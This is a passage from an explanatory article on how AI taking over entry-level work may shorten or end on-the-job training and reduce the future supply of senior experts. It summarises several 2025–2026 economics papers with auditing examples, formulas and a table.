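ratio = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

The critical value is the mathematical constant e, about 2.72. Above it, according to *Training in the Age of AI*, training is at least as profitable as before AI and its length is fixed. Below it, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

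A simplified calculation shows why e matters. Suppose a trained auditor produces work worth $100 an hour, and the firm pays juniors nothing until they finish training. Juniors stay only if finishing is worth at least as much to them as leaving with what they already know. Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but juniors must then start with less knowledge, or they would leave. Valued at the start, the firm's gain is:

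gain = T × 100 × e^(−rT)

T is the length of training in years and r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 10%, the gain is largest when training lasts ten years and juniors start at $100/e, or about $37 an hour. AI changes the firm's plan only if it can do work worth more than that. The firm then has to bring juniors up to the AI's level immediately, which leaves fewer years of free work.

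| Work AI can do | Trained auditor's output | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $30 an hour | $100 an hour | 3.3 | 10 years | 100% |
| Up to $50 | $100 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| Up to $80 | $100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 49% |
| Up to $80 | $200 | 2.5 | 9.2 years | 199% |

In the last row, AI also doubles what a trained auditor can produce, so training is more profitable than before even though the ratio is below e. A ratio above e guarantees that training is safe, but a lower one doesn't mean it will end.

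Shorter training is good for juniors as long as firms still offer it. But the gain may no longer cover the cost of taking someone on, which *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) calls the onboarding cost. If that cost is 60% of the original gain, the firm in the example still trains people in the second row but not in the third.

To apply the rule, an audit firm would have to measure how much a trained auditor produces with AI and how much AI produces alone. Few firms are likely to know either figure, especially for work like judging whether a client's explanation is plausible.

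### Learning from weaker experts

Expertise could decline even if every junior still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people as novices for one period and experts for the next. In the model, a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked with, so the best experts can pass their skill on to several people. The economy grows because of this.

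In Ide's numerical illustration, each active expert employs 1.7 novices before a new round of automation and 1.2 after it. With 100 novices and 100 experts, the best 59 experts employ all the novices at first, and the best 83 do afterwards. Some novices now learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills. The growth in output per period is:

growth = (novices per expert)^θ − 1

θ (theta) is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. With θ at 0.5, growth falls from about 30% per period to 10%. Output first jumps by 68%, because machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts can work. Three periods later, it is slightly lower than it would have been without the new automation. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

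Novices would pay the best experts to keep more places open, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills that a lender can't verify or seize. The most they can do is work for nothing. So when top experts cut places, they ignore the value that novices can't pay them for.

Automation does less harm to juniors' learning, or even helps it, if experts use the time they save to take on more projects. Suppose each audit needs three juniors instead of four, but a partner can now run three audits at once instead of two. The partner then works with nine juniors instead of eight. Ide thinks the recent fall in junior employment fits a loss of training places better than this kind of expansion.

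In an extension of the model, automating tasks that involve no meaningful contact with an expert doesn't weaken training. A junior who matches invoices alone all week may lose little training when that work is automated, but one who discusses each mismatch with a manager could lose a lot.

There is some evidence that working near experts helps juniors. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company where young software engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. But the evidence that AI is pushing juniors towards weaker mentors is so far anecdotal. It includes reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

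### Why firms may leave training to others

Suppose a trained auditor earns whichever firm employs them $80,000 more than their pay, and half of trained auditors leave for rivals. A firm that trains someone can expect to get back $40,000. If a junior's routine work keeps the net cost of training down to $30,000, training is worthwhile. If AI takes over that work and the net cost rises to $50,000, the firm loses $10,000 per junior and stops training. The industry would still have gained $30,000 from each junior trained.

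*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem across a whole economy. Each firm is too small to consider its effect on how fast workers learn, and no single junior can change a firm's plans by accepting lower pay. When people can learn a lot on the job, the economy can settle into one of two states. In one, firms automate relatively little, and cheaper AI helps managers create new tasks that juniors learn from. In the other, firms automate much more entry-level work, and cheaper AI reduces learning further.

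Because the same technology can both replace and create junior work, Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a tax on all AI could backfire. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new tasks. Garicano suggests more direct help with the cost of training. Singapore, for example, refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Competing firms could also share the cost of training staff.

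### What would a shortage do to senior pay?

A shortage of senior experts would raise their pay if nobody else could do their work, as happened in the invented town when fewer people qualified.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model how such a shortage could develop. AI makes staff more productive, so firms stop hiring juniors for a while. This leaves a "lost cohort" with little chance to learn, and firms later have too few seniors. They then hire many juniors at once, which can eventually produce too many seniors.

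In the basic version, juniors can do the same tasks as seniors, only more slowly. Firms can therefore cover a shortage of seniors with juniors, and seniors' pay relative to juniors' doesn't change. In a second version, firms need both kinds of worker, and seniors' relative pay rises when they are scarce. The second version seems closer to auditing, because a firm can't replace a partner's approval with that of several associates. Juniors who find a job during a hiring freeze may therefore be well paid once they are seniors.

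High senior pay should attract more people to the career, but it might not attract enough. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show that the supply of experts can fall even if people can borrow freely and markets work perfectly. Once machines do junior work at a cost of c, pay is:

junior pay = c

senior pay = α × ((1 − α)/c)^((1 − α)/α)

Here α (alpha) measures how important senior work is in production. If α is 0.6, juniors earn 0.40 and seniors earn 0.60 before automation. If machines can do junior work for 0.30, junior pay falls by 25% to 0.30, and senior pay rises by 21% to 0.73. Total pay over a career is slightly higher but arrives later. If someone starting out values a dollar of future senior pay at 50 cents, the value of the career to them falls from 0.70 to 0.66, so fewer people choose it. People who are already senior gain the most, because they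 get the higher senior pay without having gone through the cut in junior pay.

Asriyan and colleagues found signs of this in American industries that adopted robots. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average worker became older, and pay rose more steeply with age. Robots mostly do physical work, so these findings support the general mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be in office work.

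### If AI does the senior work or trains the juniors

If AI learns to do senior work by itself, a shortage of experts matters less and their pay could fall. The problem is harder if AI does most senior work but still needs an expert to catch its mistakes. Training juniors might no longer be profitable, even though firms would still need people with the knowledge that training used to provide. Rayo warns in Kellogg Insight that human knowledge could then start to disappear.

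AI that helps juniors learn faster would reduce the number a firm needs. In Friebel and colleagues' model, the long-run balance is:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave / (share of juniors who qualify × share of juniors who stay)

Suppose a firm has 100 seniors and loses 10% of them each year. If 10% of its juniors qualify each year and 80% of those stay, it needs 125 juniors to replace the seniors who leave. If AI doubles the share who qualify, it needs only 63, so it can permanently hire fewer juniors and still replace its seniors. If AI makes people more productive but doesn't change the share who qualify, the firm still needs 1.25 juniors per senior in the long run, however deeply it cuts hiring at first.

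It is unclear whether AI speeds up learning. Customer support agents who had an AI assistant from their first day improved much faster than others, but their improvement reflects how well they worked with the tool. Friebel and colleagues cite research in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it but worse in exams without it. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which participants who used AI gained less skill. These studies did not follow people long enough to see whether they were promoted.

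### Looking for a shortage in the data

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates producing a piece of work (execution) from judging whether it is right (evaluation). When execution gets cheaper, there is immediately more work to check. If people learn to evaluate by doing execution work, cheaper execution also reduces the supply of evaluators later, when the juniors who missed out on that work would have become senior.

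That delay can be long. Suppose firms permanently halve their intake of juniors, who take ten years to become senior, and 3.3% of seniors leave each year, the rate in Gan's illustration. The number of seniors would be unaffected for the first ten years. About 21 years later, it would be about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. Seniors' skill could decline too. An audit firm might have as many partners as before, but they might miss more errors if they had done less testing themselves as juniors.

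Gan used a language model to score how much of each occupation's work is execution. Among white-collar occupations, a score 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 7% less employment growth from 2019 to 2025, but about 1% more growth in average pay. Scarcer expertise could explain this combination, but so could a composition effect, in which average pay rises because the lowest-paid workers leave first. Gan can't distinguish between these explanations with this data.

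The slower employment growth is also weak evidence of AI's influence. It was already present between 2012 and 2016, and Gan detected no change after 2022. Most of the slower growth reflects differences between broad occupational groups, such as office support and healthcare. Comparing occupations only within these groups shrinks the estimate by about four-fifths and leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

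Gan also tested whether people aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations had become less likely to be employed than those aged 35 to 64, and found no such effect. But the test covers only people who were working or looking for work, and it doesn't measure hiring, so it can miss graduates who never get into an occupation, which is where other studies find the decline. The data end in 2025, and Gan says the predicted later shortage of evaluators is untested.

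Employers disagree about what to do. Friebel and colleagues quote PwC's chief AI officer, who expects "a shift of the traditional labor pyramid to a diamond shape", with fewer juniors and more people in the middle. They also quote Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, who called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because ten years later nobody would have learned anything. Axios argues that law firms will have to invent a new kind of apprenticeship, or they may end up with lawyers who supervise AI but can't tell when it is wrong. To find out whether that happens, Gan wants records that follow people from their first junior tasks into senior jobs and measure how well they judge other people's work.
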